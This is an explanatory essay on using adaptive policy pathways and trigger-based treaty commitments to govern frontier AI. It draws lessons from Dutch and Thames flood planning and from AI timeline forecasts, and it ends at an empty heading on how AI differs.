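# Adaptive policy pathways and trigger-based commitments in international AI governance

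## Why agree now to AI rules that apply later?

An adaptive policy pathway is a plan for an uncertain future that sets out in advance what to monitor, what result will trigger action, and what that action will be. Flood and climate planners have used such plans for more than a decade. A trigger-based commitment applies the same idea to an agreement. The parties settle an obligation now, but it takes effect or tightens only when something they have agreed to monitor passes a set level. In international AI governance, the proposal is that governments make such commitments before they agree on how dangerous AI will become, or when. Several AI companies have already made similar commitments about their own models. An agreement between states would need to include at least the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading systems.

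Most proposals of this kind rely on a few technical terms. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators like it because a developer can calculate it before the model exists. It has grown four to five times a year since 2010, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*, a think-tank analysis that draws on estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Training compute is at best a rough guide to capability. By the same estimates, algorithms become about three times more efficient each year, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model over time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in mid-2026 that treating training compute as the single number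 that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". A capability evaluation measures capability more directly by testing what a model can do, including dangerous tasks. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, runs a well-known one that estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's work, before a model's success rate drops below 80%.

### Too early or too late

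Trigger-based commitments are meant to solve the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people could still steer it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

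A technology is hard to control once it is entrenched, because firms, workers and customers have arranged their affairs around it and have a stake in keeping it as it is. Collingridge added that competition between firms and between states makes change harder still, because rivals stop looking for alternatives and race to improve the version they already have. AI fits this description worryingly well. The European Union's AI Act, which took more than three years to pass, illustrates the other half of the dilemma, the risk of regulating early. The Centre for Future Generations expects the Act to be difficult to amend, and worries that it could tie institutions to a course that doesn't match how AI develops. *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, by LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues, describes a worse possibility, in which policymakers panic about a new AI function and regulate it in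 a way that locks in its more dangerous aspects.

The dilemma is less binding than it sounds, according to the legal scholar Edward Parson in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Regulators eventually cleaned up car exhaust because they understood how the pollutants did harm even when the engines were new. Nobody can fully calculate how a complex aircraft system will fail, but civil aviation became very safe because a fairly small number of competent organisations built caution into their equipment and routines. In the 1970s biologists halted some experiments that recombined DNA while they assessed the risk, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. Parson nevertheless puts AI in the hardest group, among diffuse technologies that share one name and little else, where a rule can easily cover the wrong thing or miss the right one. However, he was writing before today's large models,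 and frontier development now shares a feature with his easier cases, since only a handful of companies do it. The dilemma is therefore real for AI, but it doesn't prove that nothing can work.

### Why a forecast cannot set the date

Governments don't know when AI will become dangerous, so they can't write that year into a treaty and work backwards. Unlike gamblers who know the odds, they face deep uncertainty, which means they do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely the possible futures are. The policy analyst Robert Lempert extends the definition to cases where the parties cannot agree on how actions lead to consequences. More research will not necessarily help. In *AI under great uncertainty*, Nordström (2021) points out that new information can settle questions of fact while leaving people unsure what is possible or where the problem's boundaries lie. She finds both kinds of doubt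 in AI policy.

Forecasts from 2026 show how much forecasters disagree about when AI will surpass human professionals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey that asked when an affordable commercial AI system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. If so, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039 and a 25% chance of it happening after 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, said 2047. In November, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind whether AI would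 be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Erdil put it at about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

The panel and the debaters differ partly because they use different definitions. But Kokotajlo and Erdil were answering the same question, and they disagree mainly about whether AI can keep accelerating AI research. Kokotajlo expects AI to take over this research, probably in 2027, and then speed it up a great deal. Erdil doubts that better software can sustain the acceleration for long on a fixed stock of chips, and thinks the evidence so far is too thin for high confidence that it can.

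Individual forecasters also change their minds, in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Automated coding here means the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes moving from "at least the better part of a decade" to 2030 or sooner over a similar period.

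A treaty whose limits began in 2035 would therefore be years late if Kokotajlo is right and about fifteen years early if the expert median is right. The AI Futures Project's predictions also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so its dates don't account for the effect of any rules scheduled around them.

### Signing now, deciding later

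Kokotajlo and Erdil gave different probabilities but agreed that the world needs a plan at either one. Lempert builds a method on this kind of agreement. Analysts start with a proposed strategy, test it against many futures to find where it fails, and revise it, whereas they usually predict the future first and then pick the best action for it. His method lets people agree on a decision without agreeing on a prediction. A trigger-based commitment is one such decision, in which governments bind themselves today to an obligation whose content depends on what they later observe. This gives them an alternative to regulating today or waiting to see.

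*Technical Policy Briefing Notes*, a guide for climate planners, sketches a route-map in which the options are to raise dikes, broaden them or retreat, and the timing depends on when conditions reach thresholds the planners chose beforehand. In an invented example, a town's current dike protects it until the sea has risen 50 centimetres, the sea rises one centimetre a year, and a higher dike takes 15 years to approve and build.

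- A signpost is a quantity or event that people watch to judge whether the plan must change. Here it is the reading on the tide gauge.
- An adaptation tipping point is the condition at which a policy stops meeting its goal, so that another must already be in place. Here it is a rise of 50 centimetres.
- Lead time is the time needed to decide on, ratify and carry out an action after its trigger is reached. Here it is 15 years.
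- A trigger is the value of a signpost at which a pre-agreed action falls due. Here it can be no higher than 35 centimetres, which is 50 minus 15 years of rise.

The town council can adopt this plan even if its members disagree about whether the sea will reach 35 centimetres in 2050 or in 2090. They still need to forecast how fast it might rise, but only over the 15 years of approval and building.

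In an AI equivalent, if any frontier model passed an agreed evaluation for helping a novice make a biological weapon, every party might have 90 days to require the developers of comparable models to meet a stated standard of security and access control. The signpost is the test score and the trigger is the pass mark. The tipping point is the capability level at which existing safeguards no longer keep that help from people who would use it.

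Option value is economists' term for the value of being able to decide later, with better information. Some made-up numbers show when it is large. Suppose a strict rule means losing benefits worth 10, and a real danger with no rule in place does harm worth 100. Regulating now loses 10 whether or not the danger is real. Waiting for a sign that never fails loses 10 only if the danger is real, so the expected loss is 2 for somebody who puts the probability of danger at 20% and 5 for somebody who puts it at 50%. Both prefer to wait, despite their disagreement about the odds. If the sign instead misses a quarter of real dangers, and *p* is the probability of danger, the expected loss from waiting is *p* × (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 100), or 32.5*p*. That is 6.5 for the first person, who still prefers to wait, and 16.25 for the second, who now wants the rule today. Deep uncertainty about the odds therefore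 matters to the extent that the sign is unreliable. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge himself advised keeping options open and favouring decisions with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of correcting a mistake.

Parson sides more with the 50% person. Where waiting risks serious harm, he would have regulators accept some over-control early on, before they know exactly which controls they want. But he concludes that rules made with so little knowledge must be able to tighten, loosen or change scope as knowledge improves. Triggers can serve that purpose too, since they can be designed to loosen rules as well as tighten them.

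### How treaties normally change

States have a poor record of making or changing treaties quickly, so governments that wait for the sign to appear before negotiating may act too late.

Negotiators first settle a text. Governments then sign it, which for most major treaties signals an intention to join but does not yet bind the state. A state consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, usually after approval at home; in the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must vote in favour. The treaty enters into force when enough states, or particular named states, have ratified it. An amendment typically has to go through the same steps. Under the default rule of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so some parties may remain bound by the old text for years after others have adopted the new one.

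Treaty rules can take years to enter into force after states agree on them. In December 2012, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases adopted the Doha Amendment, which set emission targets for 2013 to 2020. Three-quarters of the parties had to accept it before it took effect, and it entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and was still not in force 25 years later. The Kigali Amendment, which added a class of refrigerant gases to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, was quicker. It was adopted in October 2016 and entered into force in January 2019, a little over two years later, which is about as fast as one can expect from the ordinary procedure.

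If training compute for the largest models quadruples every year, it grows 16-fold in two years and about 65,000-fold in eight. To allow for a process as slow as the Doha Amendment, which took eight years to enter into force, negotiators would have to set a compute trigger 65,000 times below the level they feared, where it would catch so many harmless models that nobody would sign. If states decide and ratify beforehand, only implementation remains. If that takes six months, compute doubles, and the trigger can sit at half the feared level. The growth rate may not last, and compute is an imperfect proxy for danger, but the same reasoning applies to any fast-moving signpost. Most of a treaty's lead time goes on deciding and ratifying, and states can do both in advance.

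States need to start early because even a trigger-based treaty must be signed and ratified once. If Kokotajlo's predicted dates are right, a negotiation that began today and moved at the pace of the Kigali Amendment would finish too late.

### What the idea depends on

The parties need to be able to see the sign that triggers a rule. Anyone can read a tide gauge, but AI development is harder to observe. Satellites can find a large data centre, but the Centre for Future Generations notes that outsiders have little means of telling whether the company inside is training a harmless language model or something with military uses.

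A trigger for AI rules may be met too late to give useful warning. Seas rise gradually, but AI capabilities reach the public record in jumps, whenever a developer releases a model or lets somebody test it. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the best result on METR's measure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The best result had passed two and three hours in a single step, so a trigger set at two hours to warn of three would have given no warning.

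States may not act on a trigger when it is reached, even if they agreed to it earlier. By the time the danger was close, their companies, armed forces and voters would have more to lose from a limit than when they signed. This is the entrenchment Collingridge described, and an early agreement only partly reduces it. LaForge and colleagues favour a neutral scientific observatory that could identify the thresholds at which risk becomes unacceptable. Such a body could report that a model had passed a threshold, but the government that had promised to hold back a national champion would still have to decide whether to do so.

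## How does a plan with signposts and triggers work?

The town council in the dike example already knew that its dike fails at 50 centimetres and had one obvious next step, so it could find its trigger with a single subtraction. Planners usually start with none of this. The method they use to work it out developed over about twenty years, and it began with soldiers rather than water engineers.

Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, described a tool they had developed for the US Army at RAND, an American research institute. The Army had been looking 30 years ahead by extending current trends, which are a poor guide when the future is very uncertain. The RAND team proposed that planners identify the assumptions behind an existing plan and watch for signs that one of them is failing. Walker, Rahman and Cave (2001) made a similar case for public policy, arguing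 for policies that adapt as new information arrives rather than policies that are optimal for a best estimate of the future. In the Netherlands, Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010), in *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change*, applied the idea of a tipping point to water management. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, then combined these ideas into a ten-step procedure.

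### Working back from failure

Planners first have to define success, preferably in numbers. Haasnoot and colleagues illustrate their steps with the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores fresh water for large parts of the Netherlands. They define success as 100 years with no floods, a water shortage no more than about once in ten years, and no harm to nature. They first estimated that current policy would meet those targets for about 30 years. Newer model runs put the figure at about 50 years and showed that the original estimate fitted a much stricter target, a shortage once in 100 years. The stricter target alone had brought forward the tipping point, when current policy stops meeting its targets, by some 20 years.

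Policymakers sometimes prefer vague targets, but then nobody can say when a policy has failed. An AI treaty that promised only "safe AI" would have this problem, because it would have no tipping point. Even if two governments agreed on every fact about a model, they could put the tipping point in different places because one tolerates more risk.

The next step is to find out when current policy fails. Most studies of climate impacts start with a climate scenario and work forward to its effects. Kwadijk and colleagues instead asked how much change the existing arrangements for flood defence, drinking water and the protection of Rotterdam's harbour could take, and used scenarios only to estimate when that much change would arrive. This approach had practical appeal for the Dutch government, because new national climate scenarios in 2006 had forced planners to update strategies built on the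 old ones. If planners know a policy's tipping point, the amount of change at which it fails, they only have to revise the expected date when forecasts change. That date can be rough. Haasnoot and colleagues, who call it the policy's sell-by date, accept an estimate like "in about 50 years, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest".

Engineers can calculate a dike's breaking point, but there may be no such calculation for a military doctrine or a treaty. The older RAND method helps in these cases. Planners list the assumptions behind the plan, then pick out those that are both "load-bearing" (the plan fails without them) and vulnerable to events. Many of these assumptions are unwritten. *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar's 2002 book with the same title as the earlier report, describes a 1987 review of a proposed military doctrine. The doctrine assumed, without stating it, that the United States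 would keep its lead in long-range weapons. After the reviewers pointed this out, its writers revised it to address the lead explicitly.

Dewar and colleagues looked for what might break such assumptions by asking 16 defence analysts and officers to imagine that they had slept for 30 years. The participants could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army was now for. Their questions showed which changes they thought possible and important. The RAND team warned against discarding unlikely answers too early. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe, and this ended because the Soviet threat disappeared, which planners would not have ranked as the most likely cause.

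### Drawing the pathways

Planners then list the actions they could take and estimate how long each would keep meeting the target. Haasnoot and colleagues assessed twelve for the IJsselmeer, including these:

| Action | Meets the target until | Relative cost (0 to +++) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible water levels under the current plan | 2030–2040 | 0 |
| Raise the lake by 0.1 m with existing infrastructure | 2050–2060 | 0 |
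| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding region | 2050–2070 | + |
| Raise the lake by 0.6 m in spring | 2070–2090 | + |
| Raise the lake by 1.1 m in spring | after 2100 | ++ |
| Switch to crops that tolerate salt or drought | after 2100 | ++ |

A pathway is a sequence of these actions, each taking over when the previous one reaches its tipping point. The pathways map shows all the possible pathways together and looks like a metro map. Time, or sea level, runs from left to right, and each action is a coloured line that ends at its tipping point. Transfer stations mark where planners can switch to another line. Every route that reaches the right-hand edge meets the minimum target throughout.

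In a simplified map with four possible actions, current policy starts missing its targets after four years. Actions A and D would last the full century. Action B runs out after about five years, so anyone who picks it must soon switch again. Action C lasts the century in every scenario but one. This gives nine routes. Because they all meet the target, planners compare them on a scorecard of costs and side effects. They also remove routes that make no sense, such as starting with the largest project when a small one would do for now and the large one would still be available later.

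People with different values will still prefer different routes. Haasnoot and colleagues drew the routes that three imaginary groups would favour: one that trusts government to control the water, one that puts nature and equality first, and one that relies on markets and new technology. The routes eventually diverge, but all three groups could accept more efficient water use as a first step. This is probably the map's most useful feature for diplomacy, because governments that want different things in 2040 may only need to agree on the first part of the route and on the point where they will have to choose.

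The IJsselmeer map is only an illustration, and the evidence behind it is thin. No computer model of the area was fast enough to test the actions over time, so the sell-by dates are based on expert judgement, earlier studies and the assumption that climate and society change at a steady pace. A real plan can also have a very large number of pathways. The map works best when planners can reduce their aims to one main objective, but an AI agreement would have to deal with several dangers at once.

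### Choosing what to do now

Once planners have chosen a preferred pathway, they decide what to start immediately. This includes actions that are due because the current policy is about to fail, and cheap steps that keep a later option open. For example, the IJsselmeer may need a water level of up to 1.5 metres, but not before 2080. If people fill the shore with ordinary houses before then, raising the lake could become impractical, so Haasnoot and colleagues suggest planning rules that allow only adaptable buildings outside the dikes. Engineers who have to replace a sluice anyway can build the new one to cope with higher water.

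Dewar and colleagues divide early actions into shaping actions, which are meant to keep an assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Somebody whose car is unreliable before an important dinner can shape by taking it to a garage or hedge by arranging to borrow a neighbour's. The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell hedged when its planners saw that energy prices might collapse. It declined to buy oil companies at the high prices of the late 1970s, and after the price fell it bought reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. In an AI agreement, training inspectors before any limit applies would be a hedge.

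The RAND team had a quick test for finding actions that can't wait for a trigger. Planners first ask whether there will be any warning that the assumption is failing. If so, they ask whether the warning will come early enough to complete the action. If not, they ask whether they could act quickly enough after the failure. The action can wait if the answer to this second question is yes. Otherwise, planners should consider it for the near term.

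This test rules out triggers in some cases where they look appealing. Dewar and colleagues mention the surprise of anti-tank weapons in the 1973 Arab–Israeli War as a reason to start some hedges at once. AI capabilities that appear in a jump, as METR's task-length results did in May 2026, may be a similar case. In that case, a government could use triggers only for measures it can impose within days, and would need to have slower ones in place already.

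### Writing the monitoring plan

The last part of the plan specifies what to watch, who watches it and what happens when a reading crosses its trigger. Good signposts are hard to find. Dewar and colleagues wanted them to be unambiguous and genuine, meaning not produced to mislead, and found the first condition harder to meet. In one of their scenarios, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman, and they concluded that even UN intervention in all of the next seven conflicts would not settle whether this had happened. Rivals in AI would also have to worry about whether signs were genuine, since each could gain by making its models look weaker than they are.

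Later writers have drawn up longer lists. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (2019) proposes relevance, observability, completeness and parsimony. The last two are in tension, since a set of signposts should miss nothing important but also contain nothing superfluous. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, ask whether planners can measure a signpost and whether it gives a timely and reliable signal. They also ask whether the signal would convince the officials who must act on it, and whether it fits the way their institutions make decisions.

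A signpost can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. Sea level is close to the cause of flooding, so it tends to give an early and fairly clean signal. Flood damage comes later and also depends on other factors, such as how many people have built houses on low ground, but officials find it more persuasive. Haasnoot and colleagues therefore suggest watching a mix of signposts. Among AI signposts, training compute resembles sea level and serious incidents resemble flood damage, so an agreement that waited for incidents would have a more convincing but less useful trigger.

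Crossing a trigger doesn't have to bring the heaviest measure into force. Adaptive policymaking, the approach that goes back to Walker and colleagues, has four kinds of response:

- Defensive actions protect the plan from a challenge but leave it unchanged.
- Corrective actions adjust it.
- Capitalizing actions use an opportunity to improve it.
- A reassessment reopens the whole plan, because the analysis behind it no longer holds.

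The fourth response covers events that nobody listed. RAND's *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Civil Aviation Policymaking* (1997) recommends stating in advance the limits within which the original analysis is valid, so that breaching them leads to a reassessment. An AI treaty would need something similar. If models trained with little compute could later do what only models trained with much more could do when governments signed, the parties would gain little by tightening a limit on training compute. They would do better to ask whether training compute was still the right thing to monitor.

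### How this differs from robust decision making

Lempert's method, known as robust decision making, tests a strategy against many futures and revises it where it fails. It usually produces one strategy that can survive a wide range of conditions, while a pathways plan is a set of strategies with instructions for switching between them. For example, if future sea level rise is uncertain, a planner who wanted one robust strategy might immediately build a dike for a metre of rise. A pathways planner might build for half a metre, reserve the land for a bigger dike and monitor the sea level.

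Haasnoot and colleagues put robust decision making in the same class as assumption-based planning and adaptive policymaking, because all three protect a basic plan with monitoring and contingency measures. In the pathways method, by contrast, planners expect to replace the basic plan. The two approaches overlap, however. A strategy developed through robust decision making can include signposts, and running thousands of simulated futures is a good way to find tipping points for a pathways map.

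The choice between acting now and setting a trigger depends largely on cost. If a measure is cheap and works in nearly every future, governments should take it now and avoid the monitoring that a trigger requires. Basic security against the theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained AI model, might be such a measure. Triggers are for measures that are too expensive to adopt unless the danger proves real, provided that the warning comes early enough.

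### Where the trigger must sit

Haasnoot and colleagues find the latest safe moment to act, which they call a decision node, by counting back from the tipping point by the lead time. To turn the decision node into a trigger, planners need to know what the signpost's value will be at that moment, which depends on how that value grows.

If it rises at a steady rate, it will rise by the rate times the lead time while people are acting. So:

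trigger = tipping point − (rate × lead time)

Suppose a flood defence fails at 0.50 metres of sea-level rise, the sea rises 6 millimetres a year and a replacement takes 20 years. The sea will rise 0.12 metres during the work, so the trigger for starting it is 0.38 metres. At 10 millimetres a year, the sea will rise 0.20 metres during the work, and the trigger drops to 0.30 metres.

Many quantities in AI grow by multiplication instead. If a quantity doubles every *d* months and the lead time is *L* months, it doubles *L*/*d* times while people are acting. So:

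trigger = tipping point ÷ 2^(*L*/*d*)

A lead time of 24 months and a doubling time of six months allow four doublings, so the trigger has to be set at one sixteenth of the tipping point. The table gives this share for other lead times and doubling times.

| Lead time | Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every 6 months | Doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 35% | 50% | 71% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
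| 24 months | 1.6% | 6.3% | 25% |

Shortening the lead time therefore helps far more when growth is exponential. If the town could build its defence in ten years instead of 20, its trigger would rise only from 0.38 metres to 0.44. In the AI case, cutting the lead time from 24 months to 12 raises the trigger fourfold, and cutting it to six raises the trigger eightfold.

The lead time also has to include the time it takes to notice that the signpost has crossed the trigger. If an inspector reads the signpost only once a year, it could cross the day after a reading and go unnoticed for almost 12 months. If the signpost doubles every six months, that delay adds about two doublings, so a trigger set at one sixteenth has to move to one sixty-fourth. Quarterly readings would add only half a doubling.

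Each action has its own lead time and so its own trigger. In the example with the sea rising 6 millimetres a year, a measure that takes five years can wait until 0.47 metres, while the 20-year project must start at 0.38 metres. If the council has not decided by then, it has in effect ruled out the slower project, which can no longer be ready in time. Negotiators who want to keep a slow option, such as building an inspectorate from nothing, must set a trigger for it as well as for the quick ones.

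### When the rate itself is uncertain

Both formulas use a growth rate that planners may not know. Suppose the council expects the sea to rise by 6 millimetres a year and sets its trigger at 0.38 metres, but the sea rises by 10 millimetres a year. The water reaches the tipping point 12 years after the trigger, and the town is underprotected for the eight years until the new defence is ready. By then the sea stands at 0.58 metres, 16% above the tipping point. If the council instead sets the trigger at 0.30 metres and the sea rises by 6 millimetres a year, the defence is ready about 13 years before it is needed.

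Exponential growth makes the first mistake much worse. The trigger at one sixteenth of the tipping point is based on a doubling time of six months. If the true doubling time is four months, the quantity reaches the tipping point 16 months after the trigger, and the rules take effect eight months late. That is a short delay by the standards of flood planning, but by then the quantity is four times the tipping point. If the true doubling time is 12 months, the rules take effect two years early and the parties are subject to limits they don't yet need.

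The cautious approach is to assume the fastest rate that anyone can credibly defend for the lead time, but this may put the trigger so low that some parties refuse to sign.

A second answer is to let the trigger move. The parties could agree to act whenever the current reading, plus the measured rate times the lead time, reaches the tipping point. With the sea at 0.35 metres and rising 6 millimetres a year, the sum for a 20-year project is 0.47, and the town waits. If the rate rises to 8 millimetres, the sum is 0.51 and work begins, even though the sea has hardly risen. The weakness is that any measured rate describes the past. If planners average over ten years to smooth noise, a sudden acceleration takes ten years to show up fully, which is half the lead time. In a treaty, the formula would also give the parties a second number to dispute.

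Splitting the action into stages seems more promising. Suppose design and permits take 12 of the town's 20 years and construction takes the other eight. If the council plans for 10 millimetres a year, it starts the paperwork at 0.30 metres but doesn't pour concrete until 0.42. If the sea then rises more slowly than expected, the town has paid early for drawings but not for a dike. Haasnoot and colleagues describe something close to this when they distinguish weak signals, which justify study and preparation, from strong ones, which warn of a likely tipping point. An AI agreement could use similar stages. If 18 of the 24 months are spent on preparation, such as hiring inspectors and writing technical standards, the trigger for preparing stays at one sixteenth of the tipping point, but the trigger for restrictions can rise to one half.

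Someone has to balance the risk of acting too early against the risk of acting too late. Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019), in *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time*, treat choosing a signpost as mainly technical, because a better one reduces both risks. They consider choosing the trigger value partly political, because a higher value makes planners more likely to miss a danger, a lower one makes them more likely to act and regret it, and different groups bear the consequences of each mistake. If the trigger value is set at the bottom of its range, planners always act, and the adaptive plan becomes the same as a static robust one. If no trigger value keeps both risks tolerable, Raso and colleagues advise finding better signposts or, where there are none, including the robust measures in the plan from the start.

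## Have such plans worked against floods, and do they suit AI?

London and the Netherlands were the first places to use this method, and both have used it for over a decade. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan with its partners in 2012. The Dutch Delta Programme covers flood safety and freshwater supply. It is too early to say whether either plan has prevented a flood that an ordinary plan would have allowed. But the Thames planners have already had to revise their plan, which provides some record of how planners respond when conditions change.

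### The Thames plan so far

The estuary's defences protect 1.42 million people and include the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London that the Environment Agency closes against storm tides. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first decade, covers ten indicators. Four are physical: sea level, extreme water levels, river flows and erosion. Two concern the condition of the defences and the operation of the Barrier. The others are the people and property at risk, wildlife habitat, the estuary's social and commercial value, and attitudes to flood risk. Staff check every five years whether these are changing as expected and review the whole plan every ten.

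At the first full review, the agency kept the wall heights in the original plan and changed only some of the dates. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives the results:

| Step | Original date | Date since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to upgrade or replace the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
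| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

The upstream date depends on how often the Barrier closes. Frequent closures leave less time for maintenance, so the agency set a limit of 50 a year, on average. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave the gates open on more tides. In pathways terms, 50 closures a year is the tipping point for the present walls.

The agency brought the deadline forward by 15 years largely because of results from a computer model. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes simulations of future closures that allowed for tidal cycles, storm surges and forecasting errors as well as sea level. The change was not a response to closures nearing 50. In 2021 the agency had found no statistically significant increase in closures, and according to *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) the sea was rising at about the rate in the original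 plan.

This supports the review cycle, because waiting for 50 actual closures a year would have left no time to raise the walls. But the planners were then acting on a projection rather than on a measurement that had passed a threshold. London can do this fairly easily because one agency decides which projection to use, whereas two rival governments would probably each bring their own model.

The agency brought the decision on the Barrier forward for a different reason. It concluded that it needed more time for planning and approval before construction. It also raised its estimate of the planning time for the downstream walls from five years to between 10 and 15. So the original planners had forecast the sea quite well but underestimated their own preparation time by a factor of two or three. This should worry anyone drafting an AI agreement, because doubling the lead time lowers a trigger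 by as much as doubling the growth rate.

Even the new dates may be too late. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior officials at the agency thought London might need a replacement barrier between 2050 and 2060, because the gates were closing more often than expected and wearing out faster. They estimated that it would cost at least £20 billion and could take up to 30 years to build (Rosanes, *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*). If construction took 30 years, it would have to start in 2040, the official decision date, to finish by 2070, so the present timetable has no slack. Finishing by 2060 would mean starting by 2030, and the 2020 start needed to finish by 2050 has already been missed. On the record, the agency told the newspaper only that it was "actively assessing options", including replacement (The Greenwich Wire, 2026).

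### Telling a trend from bad weather

A trigger is not much use if people can't distinguish a real change from ordinary variation, and the Barrier's record shows how hard that can be. From its opening in 1982 until mid-2020, only three years had more than ten closures: 24 in 2000–01, 20 in 2002–03 and 50 in 2013–14. The 2013–14 total reached the agency's long-run limit, but no later year up to 2020 had more than ten closures, so a trigger based on a single year would have produced a false alarm.

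Averaging only partly solves this problem. The other years had about three closures each, so one winter like 2013–14 raises a ten-year average from three to nearly eight, which somebody could easily mistake for a trend. A longer average would be steadier but would take longer to show a real change.

Trends in river flows are no easier to interpret. Over 30 years, 93% of the flows the agency analysed had increased, but it couldn't tell whether the increases were persistent or due to chance. In records of roughly 50 years, about a third of the flows showed stronger evidence of a lasting change. However, people had altered those rivers with weirs and other works, so the trends were poor evidence about the climate.

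*Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise* (Stephens, Bell and Lawrence, 2018), a New Zealand study, tried to design triggers with this problem in mind. It counts the floods that reach a chosen height within a monitoring period, such as ten years, and calculates when a given number is likely to occur as the sea rises. Planners can then estimate the chance that a trigger fires too early or too late. The study concluded that planners can set a trigger that will almost certainly fire in time, but that it is difficult to do so without a real risk of acting too early. Acting too early mostly wastes money in flood planning, but in an AI agreement it would also give the party that had to hold back a reason to leave.

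### What the Dutch and New Zealanders learned

*Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management* (Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues, 2017) is an insiders' account of the Dutch Delta Programme and the Thames programme. Bloemen worked for the Delta Programme's commissioner, and some of his co-authors had also worked on the plans. They checked their impressions against surveys and evaluations, including a questionnaire completed by 645 visitors to a 2013 congress on the Delta Programme and interviews for a formal evaluation of the law behind it.

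They found that the method worked well for getting a long-term plan approved. It kept decisions moving, made people more aware of uncertainty and helped build political support for keeping long-term options open. This is encouraging for diplomacy, where agreeing on a text is often the hard part. But their evidence comes from the years when officials were developing the strategies, and they were less sure about carrying them out. They worried that tipping points would be hard to detect in time, and that local authorities, companies and non-governmental organisations might not stay committed once a national plan stopped being a fixed blueprint. For example, a council can plan around a dike that is certain to arrive in 2040, but it has less reason to turn developers away from the land if the dike might not come until 2070.

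Later work suggests that the success of adaptive flood planning depends heavily on institutions. Van Buuren, Lawrence and colleagues argue that a country's administrative tradition strongly influences whether such planning succeeds. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* uses a Delta Programme case to work out who should monitor what, when and for whom. Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, reviewed 238 papers and found that the method was moving from theory into practice, but that long-term planning and funding still needed attention. Some of them helped invent the method, so they are not neutral, but they are unlikely to have exaggerated its problems.

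In 2017, New Zealand's Ministry for the Environment advised councils to plan for coastal hazards in pathways, with signals and triggers for changing course. In 2018, community panels in Hawke's Bay recommended pathways for the coast between Clifton and Tangoio. The panels settled the sequence of measures first, and the councils then had to work out the triggers for moving from one to the next.

### Which triggers have fired?

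Planners have written down far more triggers than anyone has acted on. The triggers for operating the Thames Barrier have the best record. When forecasters expect a tide to pass a set level, the agency closes the gates. The Barrier has closed more than 221 times since 1982, according to Rosanes. The agency accepts some unnecessary closures because forecasts can be wrong. But each one counts towards the limit of 50, so the agency wants every tide forecast to be accurate to within 0.2 metres by 2040.

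A slower trigger has also partly worked. The agency aims to keep at least 98% of the estuary's fixed defences in their target condition. Between the five-year and ten-year reviews, the share fell from 98.6% to 97.5%, and the agency responded by prioritising maintenance of the substandard defences.

Both responses were routine, and the agency already had staff and budgets for them. The Thames plan's most expensive step, a new Barrier, is still undecided. Such plans therefore have a good record with cheap actions that one operator can take quickly, but they have hardly been tested on expensive ones that politicians must approve. A limit on frontier AI would be harder still, because governments would have to accept a very costly measure within months.

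### What changes when the subject is AI

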